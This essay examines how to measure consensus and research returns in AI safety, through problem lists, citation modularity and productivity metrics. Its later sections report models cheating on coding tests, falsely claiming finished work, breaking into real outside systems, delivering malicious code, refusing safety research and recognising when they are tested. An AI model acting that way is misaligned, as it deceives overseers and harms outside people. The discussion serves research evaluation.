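Mentors can teach newcomers what good research looks like only if they roughly agree about it themselves. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn regarded such agreement as a sign that a field has matured. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) summarise his reasoning in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*. A paradigm is a set of theories, methods and questions that a field takes over from an earlier achievement, as physics did from Newton's *Principia*. Researchers who share one can divide the work between them, build on each other's results and leave settled questions alone. A field without one is pre-paradigmatic, and its competing schools argue over the basics, which slows everyone down. Randall Collins, the sociologist of rapid discovery science, thought that agreement speeds up discovery and that quick discoveries also encourage agreement.

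If this is right, a field's returns should start to rise around the time its members agree on their problems. Eli Lifland doubted in 2022 that AI safety had offered easy early gains, calling the field pre-paradigmatic. Kuhn also thought that progress is hard to measure when researchers have no common goal. A pre-paradigmatic field may therefore be making more progress than anyone can show.

### Problem lists from 2016 to 2026

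The most direct evidence is the lists of open problems that researchers publish. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) named five and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot should avoid harmful side effects, avoid reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), explore safely while it learns, cope with situations unlike its training, and behave well even where frequent checks of its work are impractical (scalable oversight).

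*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) grouped the field's problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (which concerns the wider setting in which people use a system). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares this list with the 2016 one and finds that the earlier problems fall mainly under alignment and robustness, so the later list widened the field's scope.

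In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation. They argued that language models raise problems that earlier lists had missed. Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding, such as how a model learns from examples in its prompt. Six concern development methods, including defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The other five are social and political.

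A conference in Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which has 13 topics under risk assessment, development and control. The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also has 13 topics but gives societal resilience its own section, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It puts new emphasis on models that can tell when someone is testing them, and on checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers open problems for AI agents, including a precise definition of alignment for systems that act in many steps and standard tests for tasks that last hours or days.

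The five problems from 2016 have had different fates.

| Problem in 2016 | Closest match in later lists | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Named in 2024 and 2026 | Still open |
| Situations unlike training | Robustness in 2021; unpredictable effects of fine-tuning in 2024 | Split into narrower problems |
| Side effects | Instructions that leave goals underspecified, in 2024 | Reworded |
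| Reward hacking | Not one of the 18 challenges of 2024 | Lost its separate place |
| Safe exploration | Not one of the 18 challenges of 2024 | Dropped |

Nobody had solved the two problems that dropped off the list. Safe exploration probably seemed less urgent because language models learn mostly from existing text, whereas a robot learns by trying things out. Reward hacking remains a known flaw of current training methods, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). In both cases the technology changed more than knowledge did, so an analyst would be mistaken to treat a shorter list as progress.

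Preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images is the closest to a solved problem in the 2026 Singapore document. The document describes the science as "comparatively mature" and lists the main obstacles as adoption, common standards and safeguards that users can remove. On Kuhn's account, in a field that has found its paradigm, problems should regularly mature like this and drop off the lists of open problems.

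### Computing the overlap

The overlap between two lists is the number of problems they share, divided by the number of different problems on both together:

overlap = shared / (a + b − shared)

where a and b are the lengths of the lists. To compute it:

1. Choose lists with the same scope, preferably by different people.
2. Break each list into problems of about the same size. A dissertation, the unit that Anwar and colleagues used, is a reasonable choice.
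3. Have two people match the problems separately, searching the whole of each document, and report how often they agree.
4. Compute the overlap.
5. Record what happened to every problem on the older list: whether it stayed, split, merged with another, disappeared or was solved. Count it as solved only if researchers outside the team that solved it accept the solution.

Equal list lengths matter because a list of 4 areas and a list of 18 challenges can overlap by at most 4/18, or 22%, even if they cover the same problems.

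The two Singapore lists make a convenient example because each has 13 topics.

| What counts as a match | Shared | Different topics in all | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same heading | 7 | 19 | 37% |
| The same topic under any heading | 11 | 15 | 73% |
| The same topic, after separating merged ones | 12 | 15 | 80% |

The last row is higher because the 2026 document moved tests for dangerous capabilities into a broader topic called "System Evaluations", and splitting that topic again restores the match. Three topics remain unmatched. Metrology, the science of making measurements precise and repeatable, had a heading only in 2025, while infrastructure for AI agents and the control of highly capable systems have headings only in 2026. No topic left the list because researchers had solved it, although one year is a short time to solve one.

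An overlap of 80% seems high, but the headings are very broad. "Design and implementation: Building the system" would match something on almost any list of engineering problems. The effect of this breadth shows up in the topic that the 2025 document calls "Audit techniques and benchmarks". The text beneath it names six tasks:

- producing high-quality evaluations;
- automating evaluations that change over time;
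- setting risk thresholds;
- turning research into standard test procedures;
- building audits into decisions;
- keeping tests secure and up to date so that developers can't game them.

The 2026 text on benchmarks, audits and test awareness also names six:

- designing new benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones;
- closing the gap between test results and real behaviour;
- improving the quality and documentation of benchmarks;
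- testing safety in many languages;
- working out how to conduct audits;
- dealing with models that recognise a test.

A strict reader might pair only the two tasks about quality, for an overlap of 1/11, or 9%. A generous reader could also pair keeping tests up to date with designing new ones, and standard procedures with audit methods, which gives 3/9, or 33%. Risk thresholds appear elsewhere in the 2026 document, and counting them raises the overlap to 4/9, or 44%. Comparing headings instead of tasks reduces all of this to a single perfect match.

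### Lists with shared authors and funders

Even a carefully measured overlap between the two Singapore lists would show persistence more than agreement, because the 2026 document updates the 2025 one and they share two lead writers. Other lists also share sources and contributors. The 2025 document drew on the 18 challenges and on earlier frameworks, including those of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Stephen Casper, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj worked on both the challenges and the Singapore lists. Dan Hendrycks contributed to both Singapore lists, and Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, contributed to the 2025 one. The five main lists since 2016 are therefore all connected by at least one person, so they aren't independent opinions.

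Writing a document jointly can also hide disagreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries commented on drafts of the 2026 document, which its writers designed to bring together "points of broad consensus". This process tends to remove whatever people object to. The document reports high expert agreement on research priorities, but readers can't see how much agreement existed before drafting began.

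Funders can have the same effect. If a large funder invites proposals on five problems, applicants will describe their work in terms of those five. A later survey of the field will then find that most people work on them, even if researchers have learned nothing that justifies the choice. Since few safety papers credit a philanthropic grant, this influence probably works mainly through training programmes.

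To test whether researchers agree because of evidence or because of professional ties, an analyst can ask them to name the most important open problems before they see anyone else's list, then compare pairs who share a funder, employer or co-author with pairs who don't. If the agreement comes from evidence, it should be nearly as strong among pairs without these ties. Asking for reasons also helps, since people who understand a problem should be able to describe a result that would change their minds.

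### Agreement on problems, methods and solutions

Researchers can agree that a problem matters without agreeing how to approach it or what would solve it. Scalable oversight has been on problem lists for ten years. The 2026 Singapore document suggests several ways to approach it, such as using AI systems to supervise others, keeping a model's written reasoning readable, and building guardrails from AI that doesn't act as an agent. People who favour different methods could still divide the work productively. Disagreement about what counts as a solution does more damage, because one group can't build on a result that only another group regards as settled.

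For safety tests, the standard itself is in doubt. According to the same document, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and found that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results could not be reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Developers and researchers still agree that testing is essential, but passing a test has become less convincing evidence of alignment.

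A survey can measure this kind of agreement separately. The analyst describes a hypothetical result, such as a monitoring system that catches 99% of planted sabotage attempts, and asks experts whether it would solve the stated problem. If 14 of 20 say yes, 106 of the 190 pairs of experts agree, or 56%. An even split would give the lowest possible agreement, 47%, so a 14–6 majority is still close to the minimum.

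No survey appears to have measured agreement on open problems in alignment. The closest recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts disagreed more about the severity of some risks than others, and misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the more disputed ones. The study attributes this to the lack of past cases to estimate from. It asked about risks but not tractability, so it is only indirect evidence of agreement on research problems. Still, people who disagree about how severe misalignment would be are likely to disagree about how much research it deserves.

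Two papers from 2026 argue that the disagreement is more fundamental. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "AI alignment". In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its users or developers want. In the second, it must also not create or worsen harmful trends in society. The third means preventing future AI systems from pursuing goals of their own and taking control. Making a model less likely to make things up is progress in the first sense, and often in the second. Someone worried about a takeover may object, because a more accurate model could also be better at deceiving its overseers.

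The example shows that the goals can conflict but not how often they do, and Jha and colleagues did not count how many researchers hold each view. Part of the conflict also follows the known divide between safety and ethics authors. If AI safety is defined narrowly, most researchers might share the third meaning, and the field would look more united than the different uses of "alignment" suggest.

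Großmann objects that alignment has no general solution. Human values differ, conflict and change, partly because of AI, so there is no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, checking whether a system meets it in every possible situation is NP-hard for simple neural networks, which means no known method is efficient in all cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, this check is undecidable, so no method can always give the right answer. Finally, systems that are each aligned may still do harm when many of them interact.

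These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems are solvable under restricted conditions. Computer scientists have known for decades that they can't verify every program, yet they have verified many important ones. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a shared list of problems or progress on it, but it does show why researchers need to state what counts as a solution. Someone who wants a guarantee for all situations may never count any problem as solved, while someone who wants lower risk under stated conditions could count several within a few years.

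### Modularity in citation networks

Surveys are slow, so sociologists have looked for signs of agreement in the literature. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) proposed a method that uses modularity, which measures how far a network divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual formula is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For two equally connected groups, chance would put half of the links inside, so if 80% are inside, modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

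Shwed and Bearman found that as scientists came to accept a claim, such as that smoking causes cancer or that coffee doesn't, divisions in the citation network mattered less. They identified three patterns of debate. In a spiral, scientists settle a question quickly and go on to new ones, as in climate research. In a cycle, they keep returning to the same question, as in smoking research in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, they mostly answer irrelevant criticism from outside, as in research on vaccines and autism.

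The procedure is easiest to follow in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, where adams and Light (2015) examined whether researchers agreed on how children of same-sex couples fare. They collected 19,430 publications through a keyword search and built a citation network for each period, basing the length of a period on the typical age of citations. Modularity, adjusted for the number of papers, was high until the mid-1980s, fell until the mid-1990s and then stayed low. Because the search had picked up irrelevant papers, they repeated the analysis on smaller sets that started from the references in court briefs and a medical statement. Agreement came later in those sets, but the results since the late 1990s were almost the same.

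Low modularity shows that a literature has converged, but not on which conclusion. To identify the conclusion, adams and Light read the most-cited tenth of papers from four periods. The early papers had mixed results, and the later ones mostly found no differences between children of same-sex parents and other children.

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting communities through network data* (2012) that the method doesn't separate hostile citations from friendly ones. They showed that treating even a small proportion of citations as negative links changes the groups significantly. They also argued that groups found without this distinction are specialised subfields rather than rival camps, and that people who don't cite each other need not disagree. Shwed and Bearman, who invented the method, replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics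 had misunderstood the role of the groups. They added that they had designed the method to avoid the expert judgement needed to sort citations into friendly and hostile ones.

The reply has some force for court cases, where each side can find supporting experts. For AI safety, a language model can now sort citations by function at little cost, which weakens the practical objection to the critics' version. The critics' point about subfields is more serious here. Interpretability researchers and people who study human feedback may rarely cite each other because they have divided the work, as Kuhn would expect in a mature field.

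Comparisons between disciplines support this concern. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines and linked those that shared references. Papers in the physical sciences shared many references with few other papers, while those in the social sciences shared a few references with many. The physical sciences therefore had higher modularity, although they are usually thought to have more consensus. Fanelli and Glänzel explain this by suggesting that physical science papers cluster around separate, clearly defined questions. This is consistent with Shwed and Bearman, who followed single disputed claims over time, but it means that modularity for AI safety as a whole could rise or fall as agreement grows.

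Labels can also affect modularity. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in HIV/AIDS research rose over two decades of rapid progress, except for a sharp fall when two journals began labelling papers by discipline. *Modularity maximization considered harmful* warns that searching for the division with the highest modularity produces groups even in random networks. An analyst should therefore apply the method to one claim at a time, such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals its real reasons. The analyst should also compare the result with shuffled networks and read the main papers.

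### Measuring agreement from text

Evans and colleagues analyzed the words in papers instead of citations. They computed three measures from about 168,000 titles and abstracts published in eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011.

The consensus measure captures how far a field concentrates on a few words:

consensus = 1 − H / log V, where H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is each word's share of the text and V is the number of different words. If a field uses four words equally often, the score is 0. If one word makes up 85% of the text and the other three 5% each, the score is 0.58.

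Their measure of rapid discovery is the turnover of vocabulary between one three-year period and the next. If each period has 1,000 different words and 600 appear in both, the score is 1 − 600/1,000 = 0.4. The stability measure compares the same periods but gives frequent words more weight, so it is high when the central vocabulary stays the same. A paradigmatic field should score high on all three measures, because its core stays fixed while new topics come and go.

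The natural sciences did score higher than the social sciences on average. The ranking for rapid discovery was less convincing, with sociology and political science above economics and psychology. Sample size may partly explain this, since small samples miss many rare words and so seem to change more. Sample size also affects the consensus score, because a larger sample contains more rare words, which raises log V faster than H. Evans and colleagues got similar results with other samples, but AI safety is growing so fast that an analyst should draw the same number of words from every year.

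ChatGPT is an outside influence on these scores too, because a shift towards language models would narrow the vocabulary of safety papers even if researchers agreed no more than before. The scores therefore need to be compared with those of language-model papers outside safety.

Other features of papers are less useful for measuring agreement. Fanelli and Glänzel found that papers in high-consensus disciplines tend to be shorter, with more authors and more recent references. But conferences limit the length of papers, large teams are common throughout AI, and references in any fast-growing field are recent because most of its papers are new.

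Another possible measure is how often papers explicitly mention disagreement. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched about four million articles for phrases such as "no consensus" and "controversial" in sentences that cite other work. It kept the 23 searches that correctly identified disagreement at least 80% of the time. These matched 0.61% of citing sentences in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. At the lower rate, 10,000 citing sentences from safety papers would contain about six disagreements, so a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. A low count might also reflect how computer scientists write rather than agreement. The search would also have to cover forum comments.

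### When early agreement does harm

A field can also agree before anyone knows which problems matter. Suppose three approaches to alignment each have an independent 30% chance of being workable. If everyone chooses the same one, the chance of success is at most 30%. If researchers split among all three, and each group is large enough to find out whether its approach works, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if an approach needs most of the field's researchers before it produces anything, splitting them could leave all three unfinished. Agreement is therefore most valuable after small groups have tested the alternatives.

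Problem lists can themselves cause early agreement. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and prioritized challenges that were unambiguous and ready for research. That helps newcomers start, but if many choose from the same list, vaguer problems get less attention, and later lists will seem to confirm the original choice. An analyst can test for this by checking whether agreement rose before or after the results that would justify it. In natural language processing, shared methods and heavier use of earlier work went together. If AI safety researchers converge on the same problems but few use each other's findings, their agreement is weak evidence that the field has passed its threshold.

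## Measuring results per unit of research effort

An analyst can estimate the slope of the returns curve more directly by measuring research productivity, which is the results achieved per unit of effort. The earlier indicators measure researchers' activity rather than achievement, which is the curve's vertical axis. Researchers can publish more papers, use one another's findings and agree on their problems without making AI systems any safer.

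### Research productivity and Moore's Law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. Spending on equipment therefore counts as the number of people the same money would have hired.

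One case that Bloom and colleagues study is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth, about 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8% a year. Depending on which spending they count, the fall is 8-fold on their most conservative measure and 352-fold if they include only Intel and AMD.

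They also warn that the fall will look too steep if the data miss some of the early research. This could easily happen with AI safety, whose early headcounts are unreliable.

### Proportional and absolute gains

Much of the criticism concerns the growth rate in the numerator. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the problem with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 to 150. The growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%, so research productivity fell by a third, even though each year's research added as many bushels as before. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) likewise objects that the finding depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth.

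The difference is enormous for computer chips. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, chip density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling will add 32 million times as much density as the first one did and will take about 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have been *Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?*

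This objection is decisive for locating a field on an S-shaped curve. A growth rate divides the slope of the logistic curve, (V/w) × (1 − V/L), by V. The result, (1/w) × (1 − V/L), falls from the start. In the earlier example, one more researcher adds 0.48% to the field's achievements when there are 400 researchers and 0.25% when there are 1,000. Bloom and colleagues' measure would fall by almost half between those points while the marginal return grew more than fivefold, so a fall in the measure is no evidence of saturation. The analyst needs the absolute version, which divides each year's gain by that year's effort.

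Other critics dispute the choice of outcome. Clancy describes an argument that transistor density is only one aspect of a chip, and that energy efficiency and other features have kept improving. Another argument is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so measuring one technology at a time misses it. Bloom and colleagues can partly answer this with their health data. Years of life saved reflect every successive kind of treatment, and saving a year of life has also taken more and more research.

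Recent studies of American companies reach a different conclusion from Bloom and colleagues. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that patents per unit of research input are increasing, while firms' growth after accounting for their patents has declined. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) found that returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but concluded that results must also have become obsolete faster. Obsolescence is a particular problem in AI safety, because a defence that works on this year's models may fail against next year's attacks. A slope measured soon after publication can therefore be much steeper than one based on lasting gains.

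### A worked example

Suppose a system that monitors AI agents misses 40% of planted sabotage attempts. After a year of work by 100 FTEs, it misses 20%. In the second year, effort triples to 300 FTEs, and the miss rate halves again to 10%.

| Unit of achievement | First year, per 100 FTEs | Second year, per 100 FTEs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvings of the miss rate | 1 | 0.33 | −67% |
| Percentage points off the miss rate | 20 | 3.3 | −83% |
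| Attempts per miss (2.5, then 5, then 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 | −33% |

Returns fall in all three units, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used. But if effort had grown only to 150 FTEs, the second year would have brought, per FTE, 33% fewer halvings, 67% fewer percentage points and 33% more attempts per miss. The same data would then show diminishing returns in the first two units and increasing returns in the third.

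The analyst therefore has to choose the unit in advance, based on the possible harm. If every missed attempt does about the same damage and the number of attempts is constant, percentage points measure the harm avoided. If a single miss could be catastrophic, attempts per miss may be more useful, since they show how long the system is likely to last before failing.

The denominator should include only work on monitoring, count AI labour as well as people, and allow for the delay between doing research and seeing its effect. Some economists also adjust for duplication by raising effort to a power below 1, because adding people may lead them to partly repeat one another's work. With a power of 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues tried as a check, tripled effort counts as 2.3 times as much, and the fall in halvings per unit of effort shrinks from 67% to 56%. Someone deciding whether to fund another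 researcher should use the unadjusted figure, since duplication is one reason the next researcher is less useful.

### Candidate outcomes for AI safety

Progress in making AI more efficient can be measured by the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a 44-fold fall in the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2019. It estimates that efficiency for language models doubles about every six months, and that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing. AI safety research has several possible measures of progress, but none as clear.

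**Resistance to adversarial inputs.** The usual measure is the share of attacks that get a model to do something forbidden. Developers can train against a fixed list of attacks, so results on that list soon make models look safer than they are. A better measure is the effort needed to achieve a fixed result, such as the hours a skilled team needs to break a safeguard it has not seen before. Attackers also improve, so defences may have improved even if the number of hours stays constant.

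The value also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. It found that this safeguard was effective but might not survive further training. A test that only let attackers type prompts would have missed this weakness.

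**Rates of misaligned behaviour** are the easiest values to find for current models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures from 2026. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A low rate does not necessarily mean good behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, but two often refused to do the research at all.

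Incidents outside a planned test of alignment avoid some of this artificiality, but their rate depends on which transcripts people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic first found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, but missed a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work, found the same four and no others as serious, or one in 120 million. The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, mostly because the later scan included far more transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

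**Success at finding planted flaws.** One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it with interpretability tools. The right answer is known, which is rare in alignment. Measuring how much the tools help requires a comparison with teams that lack them. Suppose teams with the tools find the flaw in 14 of 20 models and teams without them find it in 10 of 20. The tools then account for only 4 of the 14 successes. The difference is 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 30, so the comparison needs many more models. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

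The number of **named problems solved** is closest to what people mean by progress, but it changes slowly. On the Singapore lists of research priorities, the count for 2025 to 2026 is zero. The count is also easy to inflate by dividing a problem into small parts, and a list of broad topics can stay the same while researchers solve many narrower problems within it.

None of these figures comes with a count of the people who worked on the outcome, so they could serve as numerators for research productivity but don't yet give the slope of the returns curve.

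### Separating safety research from general capability

A safety outcome may improve only because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and calculated the weighted average that varied most between models. This average accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results and served as a capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that both rankings are the same, and −100% means that the most capable models are the least safe.

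| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight experiments | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 20% |
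| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

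Small differences in measurement can greatly change how strongly a safety score correlates with capability. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with capability because it also rewards accuracy. Among robustness tests, scores on older sets of fixed, difficult examples mostly correlated with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests did not.

To correct for capability, the analyst can estimate how a safety score changes with capability across models. Suppose each extra unit of capability goes with 5 more points on a benchmark. If capability rises by 3 units and the safety score by 20 points, capability accounts for 15 of those points and safety research for the other 5, so research productivity is a quarter of what the raw score implied. For sycophancy, the correction raises the estimate of productivity, because more capable models tended to be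 more sycophantic. Keeping the sycophancy rate constant while capability rises would be progress that doesn't show up in the raw rate.

However, a correlation across models can't establish the cause. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the correction would remove some of safety research's real contribution. Human feedback, a method from alignment research, also makes models more useful. The figures may also be out of date because they come from models available in 2024. Ren and colleagues noticed that some robustness tests seemed to have become capability tests as models improved, and they recommend reporting a separate correlation for every new safety evaluation.

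Comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with a safety technique and one without, gives better evidence of what the technique adds. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring this comparison will last, because later researchers often drop it once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a good reason to choose benchmarks that are insensitive to capability from the start, but the controlled comparison is still the more direct test of a particular technique.

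### Models that recognise a test

Bad behaviour can also decline in tests but not elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges for AISI's October 2026 analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Anthropic models | Rate | OpenAI models | Rate |
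|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall after Mythos 5 to better alignment, so the apparent large return on Anthropic's safety work is uncertain. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

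The two rates of 0% also differ in meaning. When Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Greater capability may therefore explain part of the rise among OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

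Results also depend on the scenario, so a trend is meaningful only if the scenarios stay equally difficult and equally hard to recognise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's original evaluation. In the simulated challenges, which began with a record of failed attempts, the model delivered malicious code, a more specific act, almost three times as often.

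### Whether the results are correct

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more general problem. In a May 2026 paper from AISI, they argue that much of alignment research is hard to check, whether people or AI systems do it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. What researchers most want to know is whether a very capable AI system would act against people when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely give it the chance and watch.
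2. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models with planted flaws, and judge what these imply about the system they care about.
3. There is no clear standard for that judgement, and experts can share the same mistaken assumptions.
4. Other sciences correct many such mistakes when later experiments fail. In alignment, the failure that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

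Alignment research could therefore be mostly correct or mostly incorrect, and "we may be unable to distinguish between the two." A returns curve based on accepted results could rise steeply even if the field made little real progress.

More papers do not necessarily help. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the initial probability that it is doing so is 50%, ten independent papers that each halve the odds would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing, the probability is about 5%, which is 50 times higher.

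They expect the problem to get worse as AI does more of the research. Training AI systems on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people fail to notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and reviewers have less time for each paper as the number of papers grows. Accepted results per researcher could then rise while the share that are correct falls.

This argument is about what could happen and contains no estimate of how much existing work is wrong. It applies best to conclusions about future systems far more capable than today's. A claim that a defence stops a certain attack is much easier to check, because other people can try the attack. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to reveal their intentions in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways.

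### The value of partial outcomes

An imperfect measure is still informative if its errors are roughly known. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to 30%, and if it fails, the probability rises to 92%. If half of the misaligned models that would have failed instead recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 30%. A pass then lowers the probability only to 42%, but a failure still raises it to 86%.

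A model's awareness that it is being tested therefore weakens good results as evidence far more than bad ones. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. So a persistent failure is fairly good evidence that a problem remains unsolved, but a falling failure rate needs support from a second kind of measurement before it is used to place research on the returns curve.

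Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to study hard judgements where the right answer is known. An AI system could attempt research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Non-experts could use a proposed supervision method on questions whose answers experts can check. One team could hide errors in a set of papers, and another could look for them.

The last exercise could help correct the vertical axis. If reviewers find 60 of 100 planted errors and 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which 20 remain unnoticed. The true number is likely higher, since real errors have usually survived their authors' checks. Repeating the exercise each year with new papers would show whether the field is getting better at detecting its mistakes.

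Outcomes are hardest to game when an outsider prepares new cases and keeps the answers secret, as in a blind search for planted flaws. New attacks are almost as hard to game if the attackers are outside the developer's control and are paid more when they succeed. Real incidents are harder to stage than test results, but a company can lower its incident count by searching for them less. Fixed public benchmarks and researchers' lists of problems they have solved are the easiest to game, because the researchers being assessed can prepare for the benchmarks and write the lists themselves.

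## Drawing a separate curve for each research agenda

Results per unit of effort can be high in one part of AI safety and close to zero in another, and an average over the whole field hides the difference. Field-wide averages of growth, citations and agreement have the same problem. To find out where the next researcher would add most, an analyst needs a separate returns curve for each subagenda with enough data to draw one.

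### How three S-curves can look like steady growth

Suppose a field consists of three subagendas. Each follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a width of 1, and each receives one unit of effort a year, so calendar years can stand for effort. The midpoints are in 2020, 2024 and 2028.

| Year | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 52 |
| 2022 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 100 |
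| 2024 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 150 |
| 2026 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 11.9 | 200 |
| 2028 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 248 |

The total rises by about 25 a year, as if returns were constant, but by 2026 the first subagenda is saturated and the third has barely begun. The marginal return that year is 0.25 in the first and 10.5 in each of the other two. A year later, it has fallen to 4.5 in the second and risen to 19.7 in the third.

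Fitting one logistic curve to the totals makes things worse, because the curve can fit well and still get the direction of the marginal return wrong. A curve with a ceiling of 300, a midpoint in 2024 and a width of 2.55 comes within about 6 points of all five totals. It implies that the marginal return falls by a third between 2026 and 2028, but the true combined return rises by about a quarter because progress on the third subagenda is accelerating.

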